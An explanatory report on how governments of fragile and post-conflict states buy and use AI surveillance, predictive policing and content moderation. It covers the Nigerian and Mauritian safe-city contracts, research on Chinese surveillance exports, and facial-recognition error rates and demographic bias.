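# AI for Security and Repression in Fragile States: Surveillance, Predictive Policing and Content Moderation

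## What fragile states are and how one system can serve both ends

Governments of fragile and post-conflict states use artificial intelligence (AI) in security work mainly to recognise people and vehicles in public places, to forecast crime, and to filter what people post online. Police and intelligence services use these systems, which they buy or inherit from an earlier government, to deal with bombings, armed groups, gangs and communal violence. They can also use them to find the organisers of a peaceful march. Supporters cite the threats these countries face, while critics cite the conduct of the security forces that run the systems.

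### Fragile and post-conflict states

There is no single agreed list of fragile states. Two commonly used classifications come from the World Bank and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. The OECD considers a state, system or community fragile when it is exposed to risk and has too little capacity to manage, absorb or mitigate that risk. It scores 177 countries and territories on 56 indicators in six dimensions: economic, environmental, human, political, security and societal. It then calculates one overall score for each using principal component analysis, a statistical method that condenses many correlated indicators into a few numbers. A score of −1.18 or below means high fragility, and −2.7 or below means extreme fragility. The cut-offs follow natural breaks in the data, so they can shift slightly from one edition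 to the next.

*States of Fragility 2025* (OECD, 2025) uses this method to place 43 countries and territories in the high-fragility band and 18 in the extreme band. These 61 are home to a quarter of the world's population (2.1 billion people) and 72% of its extreme poor. The extreme band includes Iraq, Libya, Cameroon and Madagascar, while Nigeria, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Rwanda are in the high band. Most of the data date from 2023, so the ratings do not reflect later wars and coups. A country can be fragile without being at war, and organised violence affected only 27 of the 61 in 2023. The OECD has dropped "fragile context" as a generic label because it considers every country fragile to some degree. "Fragile state" is still a convenient shorthand for a country in the OECD's high or extreme band or on a World Bank list.

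The World Bank has changed its approach more drastically. Its last combined list, the *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations*, covered the financial year to June 2026. It had 21 entries under conflict, including Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Myanmar and Ukraine, and 17 under institutional and social fragility, including Libya, Zimbabwe and Tuvalu. The Bank's *Fragility, Conflict, and Violence* (2026) describes the two independent lists that replaced it in July 2026. One names 24 countries where at least a fifth of the population lives in areas with elevated conflict deaths. The other covers countries that are eligible for the Bank's fund for the poorest countries and score below 3.0 on its assessment of their policies and institutions. A country can be on both lists.

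In its strategy for 2026 to 2030, the World Bank (2026) acknowledged that some countries had deteriorated sharply despite fairly good institutional scores on the old list, while many small island states scored badly but had little prospect of violent conflict. The new conflict list leaves out countries whose main problem is organised crime, because the Bank has no expertise in law enforcement. Crime control is one of the main reasons governments give for buying cameras, so the list may omit countries that are important to this subject.

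No numerical test defines "post-conflict". The nearest official category is the Bank's "countries in transition", which covers countries where conditions are improving as they emerge from a long crisis or conflict. Bank staff assign the label by judgement and revise it as circumstances change. A country can meet this description while the army that fought the war still controls the police.

Much of the evidence on AI and security comes from countries such as Kenya, Uganda and Pakistan, whose fragility status differs between lists. Pakistan is in the OECD's high band but was not on the World Bank's list for the year to June 2026. Kenya and Uganda were not on the Bank's list either, although the OECD counted both as fragile in its 2022 report and neither was among the three countries (Benin, Honduras and Lesotho) that left the high band in 2025. Conversely, the Bank listed Ukraine under conflict,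 while the OECD rates its overall fragility as medium to low. A finding from Nairobi may not hold in Mogadishu, so each case below is labelled with the country's status at the time.

### Three kinds of system

In public places, recognition software picks out faces or number plates in images from cameras at junctions, in stations and along main streets. It compares them with a watchlist, the list of people or vehicles for which the system raises an alert. An alert that wrongly identifies a passer-by as someone on the list is a false match. Governments often buy recognition as part of a safe city, a package of cameras, recognition software, communications and a police command centre, sold as one project. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a 2019 study of the Chinese company's projects by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, also lists crowd monitoring,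 noise detection, detection of abandoned objects and social media monitoring among the products on offer. Cities differ widely in what they get and how their police use it. *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression*, an opinion essay in African Arguments, cites a March 2026 study that found AI-enabled city surveillance in at least eleven African countries.

Predictive policing uses software to forecast, from past records, where crime will occur or who will be involved. Police may send extra patrols to a district with a high forecast or visit a person the software ranks as a likely offender. Related models forecast armed conflict across provinces or whole countries. When the World Bank judges which countries are at risk, it consults several of these models, including ViEWS, which researchers in Uppsala and Oslo maintain. The Bank does not draw up a formal list of those countries because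 it fears that a warning could help cause the predicted conflict.

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and videos stay online. Platforms handle far more material than people can read, so they rely on classifiers, models that assign content to a category such as hate speech, usually by comparing a score with a cut-off. In a country with recent communal killings, a classifier may catch a call to burn a neighbouring village before it spreads. A government can also press a platform to remove criticism of the army, or block the material directly. It may do the blocking with deep packet inspection, equipment that examines network traffic to identify, log or stop it.

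### One camera network, two watchlists

In export law, "dual use" describes goods with both civilian and military applications. In debates about surveillance, the term also covers systems that can protect people or repress them without being modified.

Suppose that police in a capital city install 2,000 facial recognition cameras after a series of bombings. Investigators load photographs of 300 people suspected of making or planting the bombs. When a face at the bus station resembles one of the photographs closely enough, an operator receives an alert with the place and time, and a patrol drives there. Two years later, with an election approaching, someone adds photographs of 40 people who organise marches. The same cameras and code now alert the operator when one of the organisers appears to be at the bus station, and a patrol drives there.

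Travellers at the station cannot tell the two uses apart. Police in Uganda have been installing a Huawei system with facial recognition nationwide, and African Arguments similarly observes that the public there has little way to know when crime control turns into control of the opposition. The two uses differ in who sets the target, who may see the data, who can contest an alert, and what the police do next.

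Whom the system targets depends on who may add a face to the watchlist and under what rule. A judge who must tie each entry to a named offence would probably approve the bombing suspects and refuse the organisers. A police commander or presidential aide who can add names alone faces no such check. A judge's approval helps only if the law defines offences narrowly. If a statute defines terrorism to include unauthorised assembly, the organisers can lawfully be listed as terrorism suspects alongside the bombing suspects.

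Even when a watchlist contains only legitimate suspects, it matters who can access the data, because the cameras record everyone who passes. A detective tracing a bomber's movements over the past week uses the same search function as an intelligence officer who wants to know who visited an opposition party's office. The risk grows when the police can connect the footage to other records. African Arguments describes systems that can link a face, a number plate, a transaction history and a network of contacts within seconds.

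People can contest an alert only if they know that the system exists. In one survey sample that African Arguments cites, only 38% of citizens knew that their government had bought biometric, facial-recognition or AI systems. A traveller wrongly matched by the software also needs to learn of the match and reach an official with the power to correct it. Security services have a serious objection to disclosing matches, since a bomber who can ask whether he is on the list will find out that the police are looking for him. An independent judge or inspector who checks entries on people's behalf can meet much of that objection, provided the police have to obey the ruling.

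The patrol that reaches the bus station can check the traveller's papers and apologise, or make an arrest based on the match alone. A lawful case against a bombing suspect ends in court, on more evidence than a resemblance between two photographs. The police may not need to arrest a protest organiser. African Arguments lists quieter measures, none of which appears in arrest statistics: a call to an employer, a delayed passport, a reopened tax file.

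A failure at any one of these points can cause harm. Even if a judge has approved every name on the list, a squad that beats suspects will still beat the people the cameras identify, including those matched by mistake.

### Why fragility matters

Rich democracies misuse surveillance too, but according to an essay in African Arguments, abuses there more often face strong courts, an investigative press, procurement records and lawsuits. In many African states, according to the essay, control rooms get funding before oversight bodies do, and cameras go up before the law has defined search, storage or redress. The essay presents this as a general pattern, without country-by-country measurements, but it fits what the World Bank and the OECD report about institutions in fragile states.

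Control of the watchlist can also change hands. The OECD reports that between 2019 and 2023, 34 regimes in the high and extreme bands became more autocratic and 14 became more democratic, while the number of closed autocracies rose from 10 to 20. Most of the change toward autocracy was gradual, but these countries also had ten coups between 2021 and 2023, nine of them military. Safeguards that depend on the good intentions of the government that signed the contract may therefore not last as long as the cameras. This problem arose in Afghanistan and Myanmar when new rulers took power in 2021.

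Some of these governments hold only part of their territory, and in many countries customary or other non-state bodies provide security alongside the police. This probably skews whom a camera network can track. The bombers in the example may live in a valley outside state control and come to the capital once, while the protest organisers live in the capital and pass the cameras every day. A network that the government bought to find the bombers will then collect far more information about the organisers, even if nobody intended it to.

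The security forces may also be a party to the conflict. In 2023, 47 of the world's 59 state-based armed conflicts, meaning those with a government on at least one side, involved at least one country or territory with high or extreme fragility. Police who belong to one side have reasons to treat a whole region or ethnic group as suspect. According to the World Bank, governments of fragile countries may also have limited control over their armed forces, so a minister who wants a narrow watchlist may not get one.

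Poor records make mistakes more likely and harder to undo. According to the OECD, a large share of the population in more fragile countries often has no identity papers or birth certificate, and gaps in official data are especially severe for displaced people and for ethnic and religious minorities. If a system wrongly matches a traveller without papers to someone else, he has little proof of who he is. Governments are building new registers quickly. African Arguments cites a 2025 count of 49 African countries with at least one biometric system, which identifies people by physical traits such as fingerprints or faces. Even a state that holds the fingerprints of most adults can lack a reliable record of who they are.

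The danger to the public can be real even when an official exaggerates it to justify a purchase. More than 100 million refugees and internally displaced people come from countries with high or extreme fragility. People who trade beside the bus station have good reason to want the bombers caught, and they may be the ones hurt if the police do without cameras.

### Stabilising and repressive effects

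Researchers can test the claims on both sides of the argument. A stabilising effect is a measured fall in crime, attacks or communal violence that researchers can attribute to the system. A repressive effect is a measured rise in arrests, censorship or intimidation of peaceful opposition, journalists or a minority, or in self-censorship among them. One system can have both effects at once. In a single month, the cameras in the example could help stop a bombing and help put ten organisers in jail.

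Figures from before and after cameras were installed cannot show on their own that the cameras reduced violence. Bombings may stop because of a ceasefire, or because the army has retaken the valley where the bombers trained. A sound estimate compares streets with cameras to similar streets without them over the same period, using figures that do not come from the seller. Sales material often falls well short of this standard. CSIS found a presentation in which Huawei credited an "XX Safe City" with a 15% drop in violent crime and a rise in "citizen satisfaction" from 60.2% to 98.3%, but gave no location, period or source.

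Repression is harder to count. Arrests can be counted if the police keep and release records, but self-censorship leaves no record of what people did not say or which marches they did not join. Researchers have to ask about it in surveys or interviews, and frightened people may not answer truthfully. A study that relies only on arrest figures will therefore tend to understate repression, especially where intimidation has left the police with few people to arrest.

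If the square outside the bus station is calm a year later, the bombers may be in prison, or the marchers may have stayed at home after the police visited the organisers. National figures are ambiguous in the same way. The OECD found that the end of the war in Afghanistan lowered fragility in the security dimension, while societal fragility rose, particularly for women and girls. Syria's security score had also improved since 2015, from a very bad starting point, before rebels overthrew the government at the end of 2024. To distinguish security from repression, researchers need to know whom the police arrested and on what charges, whether courts convicted them on evidence of violence, and whether people still dare to assemble.

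## Who sells, finances and buys the systems

Governments usually need a loan to buy a safe-city system. In many African countries, Chinese companies have built the systems and Chinese state banks have lent the money. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives the example of a soft loan (one on easier terms than the market offers) tied to Chinese cameras and a command centre. Most contracts are secret, but there are enough public records to follow two sales, in Nigeria and Mauritius, in detail.

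### Nigeria's $470 million network

Nigeria, which the OECD now places in its high-fragility band, began buying its surveillance system in 2010. According to the Nigerian parliament's library fund, NALTF, a delegation led by the finance minister, Olusegun Aganga, signed a memorandum in Beijing with ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. The government wanted to improve its monitoring for terrorism in Abuja and Lagos. Fortune (2016) described attacks there by groups such as Boko Haram as a daily threat.

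The two sides signed a $470 million contract that August. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential buyer’s credit*, an entry in a database of Chinese lending, describes how Nigeria paid. The state-owned Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank) lent $399.5 million, or 85% of the price, over 20 years at a fixed interest rate of 2.5%, with a seven-year grace period. Nigeria paid the remaining $70.5 million itself. Nigerian lawmakers and newspapers usually put the loan at $460 million, but the finance ministry's figure matches AidData's. Payments to ZTE went through the Bank of China's branch in Shenzhen, ZTE's home city. With a loan of this kind, most of the money goes to a company from the lender's country, and the borrower must repay the loan.

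ZTE supplied about 2,000 solar-powered cameras in Abuja and Lagos, a national voice and data network with 675 base stations and capacity for 1.5 million lines, video conferencing for police commands, police databases and an emergency call system. Nigerian firms may have done some of the work, but the finance ministry has no detailed records of local subcontractors, according to Nigeria Housing Market's *Federal Government Faces Transparency Questions Over $460m Abuja CCTV Contract*. The ministry's inventory shows that 61,970 of an expected 68,005 items arrived, which leaves 6,035 unaccounted for. The ministry released these details only after SERAP, a Nigerian transparency group, won a court order in 2023 and began contempt proceedings.

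ZTE finished the installation by 2012. In April 2026, its representative told a committee of Nigeria's House of Representatives that the company had agreed to maintain the system for three months, extended this to six, and then handed it over (Kwen, 2026, *Stop Further Disbursement To ZTE On $460m FCT CCTV Project*). ZTE also said that it had trained 456 Nigerians to operate and maintain the equipment, and that the government provided no money to keep it running after the handover. Committee members doubted parts of this account. They asked for the trainees' names, and two members said that official records listed equipment in Edo and Ekiti states where none existed.

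The network stood idle for years. AidData attributes this mainly to running costs, and also reports vandalism and damage from road accidents. Nigeria is due to finish repaying the loan in 2030. By the end of 2020, it had paid $92 million in principal and $89 million in interest, and still owed $307 million.

The House had already examined the contract in 2011. It opened a new inquiry in October 2025, after members complained that the country was servicing a debt for cameras that did not work, as allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2025) reported. On 14 April 2026 the committee told the central bank to stop paying ZTE, according to ChapiOdekina's *Reps halt payments to ZTE over $460m CCTV project* (2026). The inquiry was still open on 10 November, when Diarra's *Nigeria Probes US$460M Abuja Camera Scheme* (2026) described what remained unknown about the deal.

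Nigerian agencies bought other networks after one failed. *Part I* (Amzat, 2026), based on a six-month investigation, reports that security spending grew very rapidly over more than a decade. Nigeria has bought cameras and tools for intercepting phone and internet communications and monitoring social media. Critics told the investigators that agencies had bought many of these tools secretly. Officials declined to comment.

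### Secrecy and lock-in in Mauritius

Mauritius, though not a fragile state, is a useful case because its working audit office tried to inspect a safe city contract and could not. The sale began in 2015, when Huawei sent the government an unsolicited bid, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer’s credit for Safe City Project*.

In December 2017 the police agreed to lease the system for 20 years from Mauritius Telecom, a partly state-owned company that bought the equipment from Huawei. Mauritius Telecom borrowed $73.7 million of the cost from China Eximbank at 2% interest, and the government guaranteed the loan. The police lease came to $410 million for the cameras and command centre and about $46 million for radios. For the cameras, the police pay $13 million in advance, then $16.6 million a year for seven years and $21.6 million a year for the remaining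 thirteen.

The government opened the command centre in August 2019, two months after the planned completion date for the whole project. By late January 2021, workers had installed cameras at only 756 of 2,000 video surveillance sites, and one of seven local command centres was operating.

When the National Audit Office asked for the two leases, the police said that confidentiality clauses prevented their release, and the auditors saw only extracts. The country's constitution gives the Director of Audit access to all government records, and the office called the constitutionality of the clauses "questionable". Accounts of where the footage was kept also conflicted. The government maintained that the police held it, police officers testified in court that Mauritius Telecom did, and Mauritius Telecom said that it was at a government data centre. This would have made it hard for a citizen to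 find out whom to ask to correct or delete a recording.

Such a deal also creates lock-in, meaning the buyer stays with its first supplier because it would lose too much by switching. The lease ties the police to Mauritius Telecom until about 2037, and the equipment ties them to Huawei. Huawei's own description of the project, *Safe Mauritius, the Inspiration for Heaven*, lists 4,000 cameras and 300 number-plate checkpoints, along with Huawei servers, storage and a video cloud platform. Police who wanted another company's cameras would have to make them work with that platform or replace it too. Installers also had problems with the "End of Supply" of some communications equipment, so parts of a 20-year system may go out of production long before the lease ends.

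Camera contracts included cloud computing well before the current generation of AI models. Neither the Nigerian nor the Mauritian contract covered a general-purpose AI model. But a seller that already runs a city's servers and video storage is well placed to add one, for example to let officers search footage by typing a description.

### What eleven African countries have bought

The most ambitious attempt to add up such sales is a March 2026 report from the Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute, and the African Digital Rights Network. It covers Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. It focuses on systems that monitor public spaces, including those with facial recognition.

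Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reported that the eleven governments have spent at least $2 billion. The largest sums are more than $470 million for Nigeria, $456 million for Mauritius and $219 million for Kenya, according to CIVICUS's *AI* (2026), an interview with the report's co-editor Wairagala Wakabi. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese companies supplied all eleven countries and Chinese banks helped fund construction and upkeep.

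The $2 billion total could be too low, because the researchers had no figures for two of the countries and, as Wakabi points out, secrecy hides the real amount. It could also overstate what governments have spent on working AI systems. Nigeria and Mauritius account for nearly half of it. Nigeria's figure is almost identical to the price of the 2010 ZTE contract. If it refers to that contract, it includes a telephone network, an emergency call line and some 2,000 cameras that stopped working. The figure for Mauritius equals the sum of the two police leases, and more than half of that money is due after 2026.

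The report found Chinese suppliers in every country it covered, but its subtitle, *Mapping Chinese AI Surveillance Across 11 Countries*, shows that the researchers were looking for Chinese systems from the start. This finding does not show what share of the African market Chinese companies hold.

### Who buys from China

Comparing China's customers with those of other exporters requires data on many sellers. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and two other economists, compiles a worldwide list of deals from 2008 to 2021. The economists started with the bibliography of a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. Software extracted the seller, buyer and year from 1,300 cited sources, and research assistants confirmed that 313 described a real deal.

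The economists then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in the Carnegie report. This added 15,351 sources and brought the total to 1,377 deals. To check the software, they read all 206 sources about Google that it had rejected and found two deals it had missed. Because Carnegie's set of companies might be unrepresentative, they repeated the search for 2,878 surveillance AI firms listed in a financial database.

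The final list has 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China has 250 and the United States 215. China has the most smart city deals, with 158, followed by Germany with 124.

The economists limited their main analysis to the 100 largest economies. They classed 52 of these as autocracies or weak democracies using Polity, a standard scale of political regimes. The average country in this group made 2.2 deals with Chinese suppliers and 0.8 with US suppliers, compared with 1.6 and 2.4 for the average mature democracy.

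Raw counts can mislead, because rich countries buy more technology of every kind and many of them are democracies. So the economists compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. For each technology, they recorded whether China sold any to a given country, then calculated how much more likely China was to sell it to less democratic countries than to mature democracies. They subtracted the difference for the other technologies from the difference for surveillance AI. They also adjusted for the buyer's economic output and its distance from the seller.

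On this measure, Chinese surveillance AI exports lean towards autocracies and weak democracies by 22 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 42 points (standard error about 10), so the bias probably exists, but its size is very uncertain. US exports show no such bias. The table gives the main estimates from the simplest version of each model, except where it mentions country trends.

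| What the estimate measures | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| China's extra likelihood of exporting surveillance AI, compared with other exporters and technologies | 0.474 | 0.030 |
| Extra likelihood that autocracies and weak democracies import surveillance AI from any country | 0.033 | 0.007 |
| Bias of China's surveillance AI exports towards autocracies and weak democracies | 0.222 | 0.103 |
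| The same bias in US exports | −0.015 | 0.077 |
| Rise in the likelihood of a Chinese deal when unrest is one standard deviation higher | 0.073 | 0.041 |
| The same rise, allowing for each country's own trend | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Change in an index of election quality associated with Chinese imports in years of high unrest | −0.556 | 0.209 |
| The same change for US imports | −0.671 | 0.360 |

The Chinese pattern has several possible explanations. US companies may have withdrawn from sales to autocracies. Three of the 23 in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) have published some form of ban, and the earliest, Microsoft's, dates from 2018. When the economists used only deals from before that year, they still estimated a Chinese bias of 17 points, but with a standard error of 10, the estimate is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Chinese companies may also have a better product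 for political control. In earlier work, some of the same economists found that contracts with Chinese police gave firms access to surveillance video to train their software on, and that firms that won these contracts became more likely to export.

Cheap loans might also explain the bias, given the Nigerian and Mauritian cases. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that countries receiving more Chinese aid were more likely to import China's surveillance AI, and controlling for aid barely changed the bias. However, their aid figure covers all sectors, so a loan for a particular camera network could still have decided a particular sale.

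### Unrest, elections and what deal counts can show

The economists also estimated that autocracies and weak democracies were 7 percentage points more likely to make at least one deal for Chinese surveillance AI in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. This estimate falls just short of significance at the 5% level, but allowing for country trends raises it to 9 points and makes it just significant. The economists found no similar rise among mature democracies, or in imports of US surveillance AI or other advanced Chinese technologies, but imports of Chinese arms followed a similar pattern.

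Beraja and colleagues interpret this as demand for political control. That is hard to establish with their measure of unrest, which comes from news reports of twelve kinds of event, including mass violence and assault as well as protests, threats and expressions of disapproval. A government that buys cameras after bombings would look the same in these data as one that buys them after marches. The timing of purchases is also hard to interpret, because a deal signed during unrest may have been under negotiation before the unrest began. In Mauritius, Huawei's bid preceded the contract by two years.

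Elections deteriorated more in countries that bought more Chinese surveillance equipment during unrest. The comparison includes only 46 autocracies and weak democracies, and its election index covers factors such as harassment of the opposition and media bias. The economists suggest that governments seeking tighter control buy surveillance equipment and weaken elections at the same time, and do not claim that the equipment caused the decline. The estimate for imports from the US is slightly larger but much less precise, so there is little reason to think that Chinese equipment is unusual in this respect.

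Only 1 of the 21 heavier importers of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 lighter importers. If imports made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about one time in five (Fisher's exact test). The result is weak evidence that surveillance helps autocrats survive.

The data have limits that matter particularly for fragile states. They cover only the 100 largest economies, which leaves out poor countries with the weakest institutions, such as Somalia and South Sudan. They also count deals regardless of what happened afterwards, so Nigeria's idle cameras would count as much as a network that police use every day. The researchers knew the value of only about 5% of the deals.

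Other counts of these sales are not fully independent. CSIS compiled its data on Huawei's safe cities partly from Carnegie's index and partly from Huawei's promotional material. A sale that the company didn't announce and the press didn't report could be missing from all of these counts.

### Other suppliers and what buyers want

Chinese companies dominate the African market for public cameras, but security services can buy tools for reading messages and breaking into phones from other countries. The Institute of Development Studies reports that Germany, Italy and Israel are the main exporters of malware for hacking mobile phones. US and British companies lead in social media surveillance and in political consultancy that aims to influence voters. US and European companies once dominated phone and internet interception but are losing that business to Huawei and ZTE.

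*Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (Roberts et al., 2023) uses case studies of Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia to identify the main suppliers to those countries, but it is not meant to list every contract. Russian companies have a different market, which includes former Soviet states such as Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. They sell interception equipment built to the Russian SORM standard, which gives security services direct access to telecommunications networks.

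The choice of supplier depends partly on the kind of surveillance. A government can buy cameras from China and phone-hacking software from Europe or Israel, and only some of these sales require an export licence. Outside sources of money include Chinese banks and European aid, which has paid for some security equipment in Africa.

Buyers usually say they need the systems to fight crime and terrorism. Nigeria's government wanted to reduce attacks, kidnappings and killings, and Mauritius said that real-time information would help its police respond faster. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) adds that Chinese systems are available and affordable, and that governments expect them to fill gaps in infrastructure as well as deal with local threats. CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* reports that Huawei also has its own financing programme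 for smart cities. Credit can make an offer attractive to a finance minister with little cash, whatever the police intend to do with the cameras.

Governments may leave political motives out of their public explanations. ADF Magazine, which US Africa Command publishes, cites the 2026 report on eleven countries as evidence that African governments use Chinese systems mainly against activists and the opposition, and less to reduce crime. The US military has an interest in discouraging purchases from China, but the report's researchers also describe frequent political use.

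## How face and number-plate matching turns a watchlist into arrests

Getting from a watchlist to an arrest takes several steps. A mistake at an early step can go uncorrected at every later one and lead to the arrest of the wrong person.

### From a face to an arrest

The process starts when someone adds a photograph to the watchlist, perhaps from an identity card, an earlier arrest or a social media page. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes what the software does next. Patrick Grother works at the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of this software.

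A camera at a bus station films the crowd. Software detects each face and aligns it to a standard position. A neural network, a program trained on a very large number of photographs, then converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. The network is trained to produce similar templates for two pictures of the same person and different templates for two different people. Each company's software produces its own kind of template, so police who change supplier usually have to convert all their photographs again.

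Next, the software compares the passer-by's template with every template on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score reaches the cut-off, the software sends an alert. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that developers use different scales, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of a match. The operator chooses the cut-off. A higher one produces fewer false matches but misses more people on the watchlist. A commander who fears missing a bomber therefore has a reason to lower it, though bystanders suffer most of the harm from the extra false matches.

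An officer in the command centre then sees the two pictures side by side and either dismisses the alert or sends a patrol. The officer may not catch the software's mistakes. According to Grother, leading software is far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when they are tired, untrained, rushed or looking at a population they do not know. People can sometimes do better at ruling out a match, such as by noticing a small mark in only one picture. But the software has already picked the listed person who looks most like the passer-by, so the officer mostly sees lookalikes.

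The patrol at the station can check papers, ask questions and look for other evidence before it arrests anyone. Police do not always do this well, even in rich countries. Police arrested Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey after face searches wrongly identified them.

Those two arrests began with a photograph of a suspect, not a live alert. For such a search, an officer submits a picture and asks for a fixed number of the most similar faces, say eight, often with no minimum similarity score. Without a minimum, the software returns eight faces even if the person is not in the database, and all of them are wrong. Police can run the same search on film of a demonstration. *State Digital Surveillance Risk Landscape*, a 2026 report by the US security company Recorded Future, describes protests in March 2025 in Türkiye, which is not on the World Bank's list. Police there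 reportedly told demonstrators to uncover their faces for the camera and arrested several the next morning, probably after identifying them with facial recognition.

### How many alerts are wrong

Even a very small chance of error produces many false matches when the software makes enough comparisons. Let f be the chance that the software wrongly scores two different people above the cut-off, and let N be the number of people on the watchlist. A passer-by who is not on the list avoids a false match only if all N comparisons are correct, which has a chance of (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^N.

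Suppose the cameras scan 200,000 faces a day, and each face has a one-in-a-million chance of falsely matching any given person on the list. With 1,000 people on the list, each scan has about a 0.1% chance of a false match, or about 200 false matches a day. With 50,000 people, the chance rises to 4.9%, or about 9,750 false matches a day. If 20 listed people pass the cameras each day and the software recognises 18 of them, about 8% of the alerts from the shorter list are correct.

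| | 1,000 listed, 20 of them pass | 50,000 listed, 20 of them pass | 50,000 listed, 1,000 of them pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed people recognised | 18 | 18 | 900 |
| False matches a day | 200 | 9,750 | 9,700 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 8% | 0.2% | 8% |

In the last column, the number of listed people who pass rises in proportion to the length of the list. The share of correct alerts stays at 8%, but the number of people wrongly flagged is still almost 50 times higher than with the short list. The short list produces about nine alerts an hour, which a few officers could check, while the long one produces about seven a minute.

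The calculation assumes one photograph per listed person, the same value of f for everyone, and independent comparisons. It counts scans, so someone who crosses the station twice a day runs the risk twice. The 90% recognition rate is assumed for the example, not measured. NIST uses the same arithmetic for a casino that looks for 500 known cheats among 10,000 visitors a day. If one comparison in a million produces a false match, the casino should expect five false matches a day.

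Police can raise the cut-off as the list grows. To bring the 50,000-name list back to 200 false matches a day, f would have to fall to about one in 50 million, and the software would probably recognise fewer than 18 of the 20. Some products avoid part of this trade-off by adjusting scores to the whole list, or by searching it without comparing each face with every entry. NIST has found that their false match rate stays roughly constant as the list grows. The formula does not apply to these products, so a buyer has to test them directly.

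### What the latest tests show

The best current software is very accurate with good photographs. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier to police and border agencies, announced in August that it had come first in most parts of NIST's latest test of searches in large databases. One part used a database of 12 million people. In another, which covered visa and border photographs, the company's errors had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. In 2024, software from the Japanese company NEC missed the right person in 0.15% of searches, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

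Grother also tried the software on himself. He added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. They ranked the portrait first, with a high score, even when the search photograph showed him in shadow or turned 90 degrees from the camera. Most or all of the algorithms still failed on a few harder pictures. The test shows how much poor posing the software now tolerates, though one man's photographs cannot give an error rate. Grother says a search always succeeds with a recent leading algorithm, a person who is in the database, a stored photograph that is not too old, and an unmanipulated picture of reasonable quality. He adds caveats, including twins and demographic differences.

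The demographic differences are much larger for false matches than for misses. In general, the software wrongly matches women more often than men, African and Asian faces more often than European ones, and the old and very young more often than people of other ages. The gap varies by product. NIST highlights one algorithm with an estimated false match rate about 4 times higher for West African women than for eastern European women, and another with a 60-fold gap. These estimates account for the number of people from each group in the database.

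A single product can make false matches far more often for some groups than for others. One algorithm from 2023 wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. The two people in each pair had the same sex, age group and country of birth. All the photographs were well-lit portraits, so poor cameras cannot explain the gap. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation of some groups in training photographs as a possible cause.

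False matches usually involve two people of the same sex from the same region. In a capital where both the crowd and the watchlist are mostly local, many comparisons are between such people. Suppose the supplier chose a cut-off that gives one false match per million comparisons among Europeans. If the true rate at the bus station were 4 times higher, the list of 1,000 would produce about 800 false matches a day instead of 200. If it were 60 times higher, the list would produce about 11,650. NIST advises buyers to set the cut-off for the group with the highest error rate, and to test the system under operating conditions.

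Some developers have reduced these differences, and some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. A buyer in Kampala or Karachi therefore learns little from an average score or from a supplier's success in its own country. In Myanmar, which the World Bank has listed as a country in conflict, the advocacy group Human Rights Myanmar is concerned that the army's software was trained mainly on images of men from the Bamar majority. According to Recorded Future, the group fears that this leads to more false matches among women and ethnic minorities.

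### Poor light, old photographs and broken equipment

Police cameras rarely produce pictures as good as a visa portrait. Critics say NIST uses images that are too ideal, and NIST accepts that its pictures do not cover every defect found in the field. Poor light mainly causes missed matches. NIST gives the examples of a camera that under-exposes dark skin and one at the wrong angle for very tall or short people.

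Bad pictures can also cause false matches. Grother shows that the software can give two different people a high similarity score when one face image is only 32 by 24 pixels, about the size of a distant face in a street scene. False matches and missed matches both rise as the head turns away from the camera. The US Federal Trade Commission found that a system in Rite Aid pharmacies had generated thousands of false matches.

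Old photographs are especially hard to match if the person was young when they were taken. One 2024 algorithm was tested on people first photographed in their early teens and again ten years later. Searching a database of 1.6 million people, it missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. Recognition works best for people aged 30 to 60, and some products remain much more accurate than others as faces age. A government that relies on school or identity-card photographs may therefore have trouble finding young recruits to an armed group.

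Face-matching software also becomes outdated. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while products from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily. Grother recommends contracts that let buyers replace algorithms regularly. Without that option, police with a lease as long as the one in Mauritius could be using software many years behind the test results that persuaded them to buy it.

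A camera that isn't working produces no matches, true or false, as with Nigeria's idle network and the many broken cameras in Lahore. Partial failures are harder to notice. A dirty lens blurs every face, and a slow connection can deliver an alert after the person has left the station. If a command centre counts only alerts, its staff may mistake a failing network for a day when few people on the watchlist passed the cameras.

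### What changes when the names change

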